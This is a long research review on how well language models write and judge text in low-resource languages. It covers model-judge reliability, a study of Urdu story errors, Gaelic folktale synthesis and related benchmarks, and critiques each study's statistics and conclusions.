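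When the panel compared texts in pairs, Mistral won 53% of its comparisons and YandexGPT 44%, although the speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that the judges favoured longer texts. But the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because neither model lost a comparison. The judges therefore cannot have preferred Mistral to YandexGPT in any direct comparison, and the win rates differ only because YandexGPT had more ties.

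### Judges that read only English

In *M-GATE*, by contrast, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) seem to have found that judges are as reliable for low-resource languages as for any others. Their benchmark tests 53 models in 30 languages, divided into three tiers of ten. English accounts for 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, and Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, for 0.0001% each.

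One of the two main tasks is round-trip translation. A model translates an English sentence into a language such as Dzongkha, then translates its own Dzongkha back into English in a separate request. Three small commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compare the result with the original and rate how much of the meaning survived on a scale of 1 to 5. Three professional linguists also scored 300 of these round trips to check the three models' scores.

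| Tier | Languages checked | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | German, Japanese, Arabic, Chinese | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.29 |
| Middle | Czech, Thai, Tamil, Khmer | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Low-resource | Tagalog, Assamese, Tigrinya, Dzongkha | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The last row shows zero because the judges' scores that were too high and too low cancelled out. The judges were still off by 0.64 points on average.

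Several differences between the studies might explain why these judges did so much better than the ones in Hitu and Bashkir. Averaging helps, since the ordinary correlation was only about 0.65 between a single judge and a single linguist but 0.78 between the averages of three judges and three linguists, though the Bashkir study also averaged three of each. The languages these judges scored aren't obviously easier, since they include Dzongkha.

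The spread of quality probably also helps. Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of round trips from four bands of the judges' scores. They describe this as a more stringent test than a natural sample, in which most scores would be near the top, but a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get, as the Indonesian result shows. The Hitu texts also varied a good deal, with average ratings between 1.6 and 3.4 depending on the prompt and the length, so a narrow spread can't explain the poor result there.

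The main difference is that M-GATE's judges compare the original English sentence with its back-translation and never see the Dzongkha in between. The linguists, all native speakers of English, didn't see it either. Their agreement is about whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so unsurprisingly it doesn't depend on the intermediate language. Burkert and colleagues designed the task this way because they don't trust language models to judge text in low-resource languages directly.

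Round-trip translation can also hide bad writing. A translator could easily turn "Fisherman he mend the net of him" into a correct sentence in another language, and clumsy Tigrinya can likewise be translated back into good English. The benchmark's translation scores therefore measure how much meaning survives, not how fluent the translation is. From the oldest models to the newest, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rises only from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages, and from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages. The best recent models reach about 0.74 for low-resource languages.

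### Whether models notice mistakes

M-GATE's other main task is a closer test of whether models can judge fluency, because the model has to decide whether a single sentence contains a mistake. Three linguists per language wrote sentences that test points of grammar English lacks, and kept a sentence only if at least two of five language models misjudged it. One Fijian example, meaning "We ate the fish that was caught in the morning", uses the verb *kana* ("eat") instead of *kania*, the form required when a sentence mentions what someone ate. Three of the five models accepted the sentence.

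Each language has 100 sentences, half of which contain a mistake. Perfect answers score 1 and guessing scores 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36, and the median model −0.02. Because each language has its own sentences, the scores can't be compared across tiers, but models did about as badly in Japanese and Polish as in Tagalog and Fijian.

These sentences are unusually hard by design. On a sample that the linguists had not selected for difficulty, the models that Burkert and colleagues retested scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Leading models evidently notice many ordinary mistakes and miss subtler ones. On the hard set, they also accepted bad sentences somewhat more often than they rejected good ones, by a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. A fluency judge with the same tendency would score too high, which may partly explain the results in Minangkabau, Acehnese and Hitu.

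### A judge that was too strict

Language models sometimes give lower scores than native speakers do. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built language tutors for English speakers learning one of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. Native speakers and GPT-5.2 each scored a sample of 100 tutoring texts on how well they followed the request, how much they would teach a learner, how accurate they were in language and culture, and how coherent and natural they sounded. The speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most criteria, and the gap was smallest for coherence and naturalness.

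This result isn't directly comparable with the Hitu result because the two judges had different tasks. The tutors explain African words and phrases in English, so a judge of coherence and naturalness reads a lot of English. Judges' tastes can also differ more when they score usefulness to a learner than when they score fluency. Belay and colleagues compare average scores, which can reveal a bias but can't show whether GPT-5.2 would rank the texts in the same order as the speakers. They picked GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's models lead a ranking of performance on African-language tasks, but a model can be good at those tasks without being a good judge.

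### Training a judge on shuffled text

If general-purpose models judge a language badly, researchers can train a model specifically to judge it. But examples of bad writing to train on are hard to find in languages that have little writing of any kind. MTQ-Eval, a method for training judges of text quality in many languages, creates these examples by shuffling good text. The judge learns to prefer the original to the shuffled copy, so no speaker of the language has to label anything.

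A judge can learn about word order from sentences whose words have been shuffled, such as "Net the before mended tide fisherman his in came the". Passages whose sentences have been shuffled can teach it that events and pronouns should come in a sensible sequence. Both are part of good writing, and a judge trained this way should at least recognise gibberish.

But a shuffled text contains the same words as the original. Shuffling adds no wrong endings, verbs like *kana* in place of *kania*, stray English words or idioms translated literally, so the judge isn't trained to mark them down. Once a model can produce readable sentences, these are the mistakes that matter most. Shuffled text is also so bad that a judge may learn to spot it from clues such as a capital letter in the middle of a sentence. Telling a good paragraph from a slightly stilted one is much harder. The Norwegian fluency scorer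 was trained on pairs made from learners' corrected sentences and from translation into English and back, which are closer to what a fluency judge has to detect. But most small languages have neither a collection of corrected learners' texts nor a decent translation system.

### Which results rest on unchecked judges

Researchers often check their language-model judges, but not always in the languages where they use them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language. In two more they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in the other eight they did neither. Three of those eight papers used judges on text in low-resource languages: one in Nepali, one in Yoruba, and one in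 18 languages including Swahili and Telugu.

Checking a judge in one language may give little evidence of how well it works in others. One paper in the review built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the 33 papers reviewed, 15 relied on judges from a single family of models. This is especially risky in small languages, because so few models can write them at all that the judge may belong to the same family as the writer, and models tend to give higher scores to text like their own.

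Beibitkhan's finding that leading models write almost flawless Kazakh and Mongolian is the published claim about fluency most vulnerable to a model judge's errors, because it depends entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores. A judge that overrates weak writing would produce the same pattern Beibitkhan reports, in which fluency seems to hold up while accuracy falls.

Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of their Nepali text, and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages it covers. Belay and colleagues report that training raised their Llama tutor's average score from 58.5% to 69.9%, as judged by GPT-5.2. They compared GPT-5.2's scores with those of speakers, but only on average, and the criteria cover much more than fluency.

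Other results depend less on model judges than they seem to. Lecorvé and colleagues reported gains scored partly by a model, but Wolof speakers backed them up. CLaS-Bench, like Kew and colleagues, used model judges only for helpfulness and relevance, not fluency.

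## Whether longer stories hold together

Most of the texts that speakers and model judges have scored are sentences or short paragraphs. A story of several pages is harder to write because each new sentence has to agree with everything before it. For example, a fisherman's name, age and wife have to stay consistent, and if he sells his boat in spring, he can't row out in it that summer. In many languages, the grammar also has to stay consistent. An Urdu verb usually shows whether its subject is male or female, so a writer who introduces a heroine has to use feminine verb endings for her throughout the story.

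Longer stories can also help show which skills transfer from English and which require exposure to the target language. Remembering that a boat in the story is gone doesn't depend on the language, so a model that can do it in English should be able to do it in Urdu. But it has to learn Urdu's feminine endings from text in Urdu or a close relative such as Hindi.

### Ninety-three stories in Urdu

The most detailed study of longer writing is about Urdu, the national language of Pakistan. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 each write one story for each of 31 titles. They did this in November 2025, so newer models have since replaced all three. The prompt asked for 2,000 words in a Pakistani setting, and the stories averaged 1,587 words for GPT, 1,382 for Qwen and 1,934 for DeepSeek. The titles came from four places:

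- ten were translations of foreign titles, mostly English classics such as "The Lottery";
- eleven were from Urdu literature;
- four were fables;
- six were inventions of the researchers, so no model could have read a story by that name.

A native speaker marked the errors in all 93 stories, and four others independently marked 60 of the stories. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it combines the error labels with much easier ones, such as the names of characters and cities. The team does not report agreement for each label, so it is unclear how often two readers agreed that something was a contradiction.

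The published error table has a problem. Its rows for agreement errors and for grammatical but meaningless sentences are identical for every model (41, 92 and 39), so one of them is probably a copying mistake and neither is safe to use. These are the other counts:

| Label | GPT-5.1 | Qwen-3-Max | DeepSeek-3.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 72 | 138 | 106 | 316 |
| Spelling errors | 16 | 40 | 52 | 108 |
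| Missing spaces between words | 79 | 11 | 50 | 140 |
| Long dashes | 261 | 320 | 42 | 623 |
| Mismatches with context | 8 | 21 | 21 | 50 |
| Western objects or customs out of place | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Words with letters from another script | 11 | 14 | 61 | 86 |

The paper's total of 1,675 errors is less alarming than it sounds, because more than a third of them are dashes. Urdu writers seldom use dashes, so these suggest English habits, though few readers would call them mistakes. Excluding agreement errors, GPT made one grammar error in about 680 words, DeepSeek one in 565 and Qwen one in 310.

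The ranking of the models is uncertain. The team had each model write five of the stories twice more and marked the errors in the new versions. GPT's error count rose from 19 in one round to 47 in the next, while DeepSeek's fell from 46 to 17. Qwen had the most errors in the main set but the fewest over the two extra rounds.

### Three mistakes explained

Qwen generated the sentence *Zarīn khāmōshī sē bandūq nīchē rakh dī*, meaning "Zarin quietly put the gun down", but left out the word *nē* after Zarin's name. Urdu uses *nē*, an ergative marker, after the person who has completed an action on something, and English has nothing like it. The mistake is confined to one sentence, so it is a failure of fluency, not coherence.

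The second example needs more context. Urdu has one word for a father's mother, *dādī*, and another for a mother's mother, *nānī*. In a DeepSeek story the characters visit the mother's side of the family, and the grandmother they meet there is *dādī ammā*. The sentence is fine on its own, and only a reader who remembers whose house it is will notice anything wrong. (Another of the paper's kinship examples seems to be mistaken. It faults Qwen for having a man call his sister's son *bhānjā*, which the paper itself translates as "sister's son".)

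DeepSeek was also inconsistent about the gender of its heroines. It would introduce a woman with feminine verbs and switch to masculine ones some sentences later, writing *jāntā* for "knows" instead of *jāntī*. One girl wears a man's turban. Here too each sentence is grammatical by itself, and the error shows only when the sentences are read together.

Readers can spot other contradictions without knowing Urdu. One paragraph of a Qwen story describes a daughter as both lost five years ago and still being educated, and one story puts a chandelier inside a bus.

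All of these coherence errors belong to the row with 50 cases, which also includes statements that are wrong about the world or about Pakistani customs. There is roughly one case for every two stories, and GPT's 31 stories contain only 8. Adeeba and colleagues say that kinship terms are the largest group, but they give no separate counts for kinship terms, the heroines or the plain contradictions. In their abstract, they write that the stories "lack coherence", but 50 cases in 152,000 words are too few to support that. Still, one contradiction can ruin a story, and readers marking a text sentence by sentence may overlook some.

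The worst failure of coherence came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which began repeating itself in loops after about 500 words. The team left it out of the table, so the three models counted there could all finish a story.

### Overused titles and stray letters

The models also leaned heavily on the titles they were given. Adeeba and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{title repetition rate}=100\times\frac{\text{times the exact title appears after the opening line}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

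Ismat Chughtai's 1942 story "The Quilt" uses a quilt to hint at desire between two women. Given that title, Qwen wrote a story about a quilt and used the word 35 times. For four titles, the researchers could compare the models with the original authors:

| Title | Original author | GPT-5.1 | Qwen-3-Max | DeepSeek-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Quilt | 0.52 | 1.17 | 2.79 | 1.30 |
| The Overcoat | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 1.76 |
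| Warm Coat | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Cold Meat | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The models used the title more often than the human writers did in 11 of the 12 comparisons. These writers are the study's only human baseline, and a demanding one, because they are among the most admired in Urdu. An ordinary person asked for a story called "The Quilt" might also mention the quilt often.

As an English baseline, the same models wrote 21 stories using seven of the translated titles. These averaged 0.10 on this measure, compared with 0.41 for the Urdu stories. But the Urdu average includes the titles from Urdu literature, which had the highest rates. Among the translated titles, "The Letter" averaged 2.35, and the other nine come to 0.26. The gap between the languages is probably real but smaller than the paper suggests.

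Letters from other scripts appeared in 24 of the 93 stories, 15 of them by DeepSeek. Most were Latin, as when a model wrote "hospital" in English. Ten of Qwen's 14 cases were the same misspelling of one word, repeated within a single story. DeepSeek added the English ending *-ities* to the Urdu word for "formal" and wrote "serious" in Chinese and "sincerity" in Russian. These foreign words had the right meaning for their sentences, as the translation barrier hypothesis would predict when the final translation step fails. DeepSeek also had characters speak whole lines of Punjabi, which a count of foreign letters would miss.

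### What a proofreader could repair

Adeeba and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-5.5, proofread 15 of the finished stories. The abstract calls this few-shot prompting, presumably because the instructions included a few sample corrections. GPT-5.5's corrections matched about 90% of the errors that people had marked in grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing. It was less reliable with meaningless sentences, and it caught a few wrong kinship terms. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 changed text that was already correct.

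GPT-5.5 did not fix the heroines who turned male, the switches into Punjabi or a Muslim character's cremation. The paper concludes that proofreading cannot supply the memory and cultural knowledge these repairs require. That doesn't follow, because the instructions listed only five kinds of error, which did not include contradictions with earlier text, and told the model to change as little as possible and never rewrite a sentence. GPT-5.5 received the whole story as a numbered list, so the instructions could have included checking for contradictions.

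### Do the mistakes come from English?

The paper attributes many of these errors to the models producing Urdu words while representing meaning in an English way. The missing *nē* and the grandmother error both fit this explanation, since English has no word like *nē* and uses one word for both maternal and paternal grandmothers. A rickshaw driver in one GPT story also refers to a "gas station", which surely comes from American English, since a Pakistani would say "petrol pump".

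Other examples fit less well. The paper criticises GPT for putting yellow wallpaper in a village bedroom, where Pakistanis would use limewash, but one of the titles it was given was "The Yellow Wallpaper", so the model was almost certainly following its prompt. The masculine verbs used for heroines are a bigger difficulty. English has "she" where Urdu has one pronoun for both sexes, so a model that represented its characters in an English form should keep track of a woman's sex rather well. A drift towards masculine verbs looks more like a model defaulting to the more common Urdu form. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, confused the words for maternal and paternal grandmother, even though Chinese distinguishes them as Urdu does.

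Too little exposure to Urdu would explain nearly all the grammar errors equally well. *Nē* appears only with completed actions on an object, so most Urdu clauses lack it, and a model that had half-learned the rule would often leave it out. Unlike Bafna and colleagues, Adeeba and colleagues did not examine the models' hidden states, and their error counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

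Testing the same models on Hindi stories could show whether their errors in Urdu come from English representations or from scarce text. Hindi has almost the same grammar as Urdu, including *nē* and verbs that show gender, but far more text online. The models should make these errors about as often in Hindi if English representations cause them, but far less often if scarce text does.

### Shorter stories in Javanese, Sundanese and Persian

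Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the coherence of five-sentence stories written by six models and by people in Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Java. Two native speakers of each language rated 50 stories from each source on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Writer | Sundanese coherence | Sundanese fluency | Javanese coherence | Javanese fluency |
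|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Command R+ | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier and have been replaced by much better ones, so the scores themselves are out of date, but the pattern in them is more interesting. Every model scored higher for coherence than for fluency in both languages, and Gemma's Javanese stories were nearly as coherent as a person's but much less fluent. This would be expected if the ability to put events in a sensible order carries over from other languages more easily than grammar and idiom do. But the stories are only about 40 words long, so the models had little chance to lose track of earlier details.

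The paper's conclusion lists cultural accuracy among the models' weaknesses, but its ratings contradict this for the two best models. Both readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories culturally relevant, the same share as for stories written by people. In Javanese, the figures were 68% for GPT-4o and 66% for people.

In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts by asking models for children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. They compared these with published stories, which average 369 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the stories from 1 to 5. The table shows scores for the simplest prompt.

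| Writer | Fluency | Fit with the proverb's meaning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.55 | 4.69 | 3.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.65 | 3.51 | 3.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.70 | 2.87 | 2.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.65 | 2.37 | 2.08 |

Habibzadeh and colleagues say that modern models "rarely make explicit grammatical errors", and offer this as a reason why their three human raters agreed only moderately on fluency. Nobody counted the errors, and the raters had read only stories by people and by GPT-4.1. The remark can hardly apply to Mistral, since a fluency score of 2 means noticeable errors and 3 means some. The researchers had also dropped six other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, because those models often produced nonsense, non-Persian characters or stories unrelated to the proverb.

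The larger gap is in meaning. The proverb "With a new sleeve, eat the rice" is a cynical comment that people respect fine clothes more than character, but GPT-4.1 wrote a story with the opposite moral, that character matters more than clothes. Such a story can still be consistent from beginning to end. The scores for fit therefore measure whether a model understood the proverb, and the study doesn't score coherence separately.

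Revision improved meaning but slightly reduced fluency. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma criticised and rewrote its own stories three times, the score for fit rose from 3.54 to 3.75 and fluency fell from 4.33 to 4.21. Three people compared the original and revised versions of 40 stories without knowing which was which, and the majority preferred the revised version of 26.

### The same prompt in eight languages

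A model may also write a different kind of story when the language changes. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 349,920 bedtime stories in eight languages from Qwen3 8B and two small Llama models. Native speakers translated the prompts, which asked for 300 to 500 words and varied the child's gender, which parent was asking, and the family's nationality, religion and class.

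Another model then listed the adjectives describing each main character, along with the settings and cultural references. For a group of words $C$, such as those about caring for others, the researchers compared stories for boys and for girls:

$$S_C=\ln\frac{P(C\mid\text{boy})}{P(C\mid\text{girl})}.$$

If caring words made up 6% of the adjectives in boys' stories and 9% in girls' (invented figures), the score would be $\ln(6/9)=-0.41$. Both eight-billion-parameter models used caring words more in girls' stories in every language. Qwen's scores followed similar patterns in most languages, but the larger Llama's English scores bore little resemblance to its scores in several other languages, and sometimes showed the opposite pattern.

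Llama's result counts slightly against the idea that models plan in something like English and translate at the end, because the plan itself seems to change with the language. But the measurement has weak points. Two annotators checked 800 of the extractions and found at least partial support in the story for about 86% of them, relying on translation tools for languages they did not read well.

None of this measures coherence, since a story about a kind girl in a kitchen can hold together as well as one about a brave boy in a forest. The most useful figure for writing quality comes from a filtering step before the analysis, when Ouyang and colleagues discarded every story that a language classifier did not recognise with more than 50% confidence. At least 95% of the stories passed in seven of the languages, but only 49.3% passed in Swahili, including 31.3% of the Swahili stories by Llama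 3.1 8B. Ouyang and colleagues say that the larger models maintained high quality in all languages, but their Swahili figures contradict this.

### Coherence against an English baseline

The Urdu study used its 21 English stories to compare titles, plots and characters, but did not count their grammatical errors or contradictions. Models also lose coherence in long English stories, so some of the 50 mismatches might have occurred in any language. Without an English count, the study cannot show whether GPT-5.1 loses coherence by switching to Urdu, or how much.

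Ratings of much weaker models do allow the comparison. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues had three small models write short stories about daily life in Egypt and China, both in English and in Arabic or Chinese. Two native speakers from each country rated the stories' coherence from 1 to 10.

| Model | Egypt, in English | Egypt, in Arabic | China, in English | China, in Chinese |
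|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Llama, from a family whose training text was about 92% English, wrote a coherent story in English but an incoherent one in Arabic, which isn't even a low-resource language. Its coherence score was nearly seven points lower in Arabic. The two Egyptian raters barely agreed with each other on the English stories (their scores had a correlation of 0.2), but that can't account for such a large gap. Llama's Arabic may have been too poor for readers to judge the plot, since its fluency score was just as low, at 2.1.

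*TALES* (2025) compares stories in English with stories in Indian languages, and its low-resource group contains Urdu and eight others, including Punjabi and Telugu. Stories in that group averaged four times as many errors and misrepresentations as stories in English. Most were language errors, but logical errors were also more frequent in the Indian languages. Kinship, which Adeeba and colleagues found to be the main problem in Urdu, caused relatively few errors, while food caused many. The two studies define their categories differently, so they may not really disagree, but the difference is a reason not to treat kinship errors as typical.

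Studies have measured a loss of coherence in small models outside English and an increase in logical errors in Indian languages. For leading models, so far there are only examples of the errors that only a long story can reveal, such as a heroine changing sex or a lost daughter still at her lessons. Counting these errors automatically would be risky, because some models rate incoherent stories almost as highly as coherent ones. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B gave coherent stories an average of 6.65 and incoherent ones 6.63, although Llama 3.1 70B did separate them, with 6.43 and 4.68. The easiest next step is probably to have the Urdu annotators, or anyone with good English, mark the errors in the 21 existing English stories.

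## Folktales and translated stories as test material

A comparison with English, which the Urdu study lacked, is easier to set up when a story already exists in both languages. Children's publishers and folklore archives hold thousands of such stories. Many languages also have little other material to test with. In *GAIfE*, Tapo, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025) describe their project to produce children's books in Bambara, the main language of Mali. Before that paper, the online Bloom Library had ten Bambara books out of about 19,000, six of them Bible stories and four about health.

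### The main collections

| Collection | Source of the stories | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCS-350 | Two free libraries of children's books | More than 350 | About 52,000 stories |
| ASPEN | African children's stories and their translations | 31, besides English | At most 28 stories per language |
| Regional Tiny Stories | Machine translations and new stories by a language model | Hindi, Bengali, Marathi | About 10 million stories |

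In *LIMIT*, Agarwal, Alam and Anastasopoulos (2023) compiled MCS-350 from African Storybook, which covers over 200 African languages, and StoryWeaver, a site run by the Indian publisher Pratham Books. People check stories on both sites, but some translations are abandoned and some finished stories are never verified. The team filtered these out automatically and warns that some noise remains.

The collection covers many languages but has little text in each. Its eight largest language families have about 462,000 sentences in 312 languages, or roughly 1,500 per language, and most of the stories must be very short. Agarwal and colleagues built it to test translation and language identification. The best of five existing language classifiers scored only 0.18 out of 1 on it, largely because it had not been trained on most of the languages. For many of these languages, a tester therefore could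 not rely on a standard program to check that a model's story is in the right language.

*Little Red Riding Hood Goes Around the Globe* (Razumovskaia, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASPEN, a set of African stories in 31 languages. None of the languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa, because the source project translates African stories for the rest of the world, but they include Pashto, Kurdish and three varieties of Tibetan. The experiments covered only German, Italian and Russian, with 25 test stories each in German and Italian and seven in Russian, so they provide no evidence about low-resource languages.

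The third collection extends TinyStories, a 2023 project in which very small models learned to write coherent English from stories with a preschool vocabulary. In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) machine-translated about 1.8 million of these stories into both Hindi and Bengali. They also had GPT-4o mini write 2.2 million new stories in each of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

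### From English summary to Gaelic tale

Scottish Gaelic has about 70,000 speakers in Scotland and some 150 million tokens of digital text. Archives hold thousands of hours of recorded Gaelic storytelling, and a speech recogniser that could transcribe them would need far more narrative text than the million or so words available. Lamb, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising a Corpus of Gaelic Traditional Narrative with Cross-Lingual Text Expansion*, tried to produce that text with GPT-4o:

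1. They took 384 transcribed folktales with English summaries and had GPT-4o shorten each summary to six or seven sentences.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn the short summary into the genuine Gaelic tale. One version learned from all 384 tales and another from only the 100 longest.
3. They gave the models English summaries to expand into new Gaelic tales.
4. They trained a separate, very simple language model on the new tales alone. It counts short sequences of tokens and predicts each token from the four before it.
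5. They measured the simple model's perplexity on 158 genuine tales from another archive.

If GPT-4o's tales resemble real ones, a model trained only on GPT-4o's tales should have a low perplexity on real tales, meaning it predicts them well. The table's word totals are the number of tales multiplied by their average length.

| What the simple model learned from | Tales | Total words | Perplexity on genuine tales | Unknown words per 1,000 |
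|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 48 | 13,600 | 604.3 | 23 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 384 tales | 48 | 15,900 | 274.2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the 100 longest | 48 | 17,300 | 258.4 | 13 |
| Genuine tales | 48 | 30,300 | 140.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the 100 longest | 1,857 | 476,000 | 150.3 | 10 |
| The 100 longest genuine tales | 100 | 197,000 | 93.9 | 8 |
| The last two sets together | 1,957 | 673,000 | 95.7 | 12 |

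Fine-tuning on a hundred tales cut perplexity by 57%. Some of that could be an effect of length, because the fine-tuned model wrote longer tales and so gave the simple model more to learn from. The larger run allows a rough correction. If perplexity falls as a fixed power $k$ of the number of words, then

$$\frac{258.4}{150.3}=\left(\frac{476}{17.3}\right)^{k},\qquad k\approx 0.16.$$

The fine-tuned model's 48 tales had 27% more words than the original model's, which should lower perplexity by a factor of $1.27^{0.16}\approx 1.04$. Correcting for this would lower the original model's perplexity from 604 to about 581, so length accounts for only about 23 of the 346 points of improvement. The same correction for the length of the genuine tales lowers the fine-tuned model's perplexity from 258 to about 236, still far above the genuine tales' 140.

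The fine-tuned models may have had another advantage. Lamb and colleagues describe the summaries in step 3 as held out from training, but their discussion of the results says the 48 tales came from summaries in the fine-tuning set. If so, the fine-tuned models had already seen the real tales those summaries describe. This problem does not affect the 1,857 tales in the larger run, which came from a separate archive's summaries.

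In that run, the simple model learned more from 30,000 words of genuine storytelling than from nearly half a million words generated by GPT-4o, and adding the generated tales to the genuine ones made its predictions slightly worse. The generated text made up about 70% of that mixture, which may have given it too much influence. Giving it less weight might have produced a small gain, though the paper doesn't report trying this. Lamb and colleagues say that adding generated text did help with Gaelic news scripts.

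The unknown words are those in neither a large Gaelic dictionary nor a large English one. The team checked 100 of them by hand and found that 68 were inventions, while most of the others were legitimate compounds, misspellings or dialect forms. One tale uses *maighstir-sgioblaid* for "captain", which seems to add a meaningless ending to the start of *sgiobair*, "skipper". Another uses the invented word *shùisg* for "spat" or "vomited", which Lamb and colleagues found perfectly understandable. At least one published rate is wrong, because a mixture of texts with 8 and 10 unknown words per 1,000 cannot have 12.

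### What the generated tales lacked

Perplexity gives no reason for a bad score, so the team also looked for features typical of Gaelic storytelling.

| Feature | Genuine tales | Generated tales |
|---|---|---|
| Opening formula *bha siud ann* ("that was there") | 17% of tales | None |
| Plainer opening, such as "there was once a laird" | 5% of tales | 18% of tales |
| Closing formula *agus dhealaich mi riutha* ("and I departed from them") | 26% of tales | None |
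| *Arsa* ("quoth") before or after speech | 37.6 per 1,000 words | 16.4 per 1,000 words |
| Clauses of the type "he did it and they asleep" | 0.8 per 1,000 words | 0.2 per 1,000 words |

Lamb and colleagues suggest that the model left out the closing formula because it had drifted from its training by the end of a tale. Their cap of 1,000 tokens per output may also have contributed by cutting off some of the longer tales, but the average length was 256 words, so most probably finished normally.

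When a genuine narrator ends with *agus dhealaich mi riutha*, a simple model that was not trained on the phrase gives it a low probability, which raises the perplexity score. Island place names and *arsa* have the same effect. The score therefore measures resemblance to mid-century oral storytelling, and correct Gaelic is only part of that. It barely measures coherence, because a model that uses only the previous four tokens would learn nearly the same thing from the same sentences in shuffled order.

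A good contemporary Gaelic short story would probably score badly too, since its author would have no reason to use the old formulas. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the original GPT-4o is a partial example. Its sample tale reminded Lamb and colleagues of a nineteenth-century homily, which is the wrong style for a folktale, so the perplexity of 604 could reflect the style, bad Gaelic or both.

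The fine-tuned model's sample uses the masculine pronoun for *brot* ("broth") and the feminine one for *feòil* ("meat"), a distinction that is fading from spoken Gaelic. None of the scores would capture this strength. The genuine version of the same story uses the English word "soup". Genuine tales contained about twice as much English as generated ones, so counting English words as errors would have favoured the generated tales.

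### Sorting folktales

Meaney, Alex and Lamb (2024) also used the Gaelic archive, together with an Irish one, to test models that process text without generating it. For *Evaluating and Adapting Large Language Models to Represent Folktales in Low-Resource Languages*, they assembled 4,692 tales and trained classifiers to sort them into four types, such as magic tales and jokes, and to identify the narrator's gender. The scores below are for tale type, and a perfect score is 1.

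| Classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| gaBERT, trained on Irish, then adapted to folktales and long texts | 0.69 |
| Word counts with a simple statistical classifier | 0.68 |
| LaBSE, multilingual, unadapted | 0.62 |
| gaBERT, unadapted | 0.56 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual, unadapted | 0.43 |
| mBERT, multilingual, unadapted | 0.40 |
| Always answering "magic" | 0.37 |

Two well-known models that officially cover Irish did barely better than giving the same answer every time, which is a reason not to rely on a developer's list of supported languages. But plain word counts worked well, which shows that the task requires little Irish. A tale full of giants and kings is probably a magic tale, whatever order the words come in. A model could do well without any grasp of grammar, and a poor result might have nothing to do with the language. gaBERT's score rose from 0.56 to 0.67 when it could read 4,096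 tokens of a tale instead of 512, so much of its difficulty came from not seeing the whole story.

### Plots the model already has

A famous story is a risky test of coherence because it may be in the model's training data. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated short passages from 20 English books into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. They found no published translations of the books in these languages, but GPT-4o still named the book and its author for 69% of the passages.

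GPT-4o had evidently connected a Sesotho passage with a book it knew from other languages. But when the researchers hid a character's name, it supplied the right one only 6% of the time, so recognising a book is much easier than recalling its details. The researchers did not ask for retellings. A model that recognises *Alice in Wonderland* in Yoruba could probably also follow its plot when writing in Yoruba, and much of the story's coherence would then come from Lewis Carroll, though the model would still have to produce the grammar itself. One precaution is to make up titles, as Adeeba and colleagues did for six of their Urdu stories.

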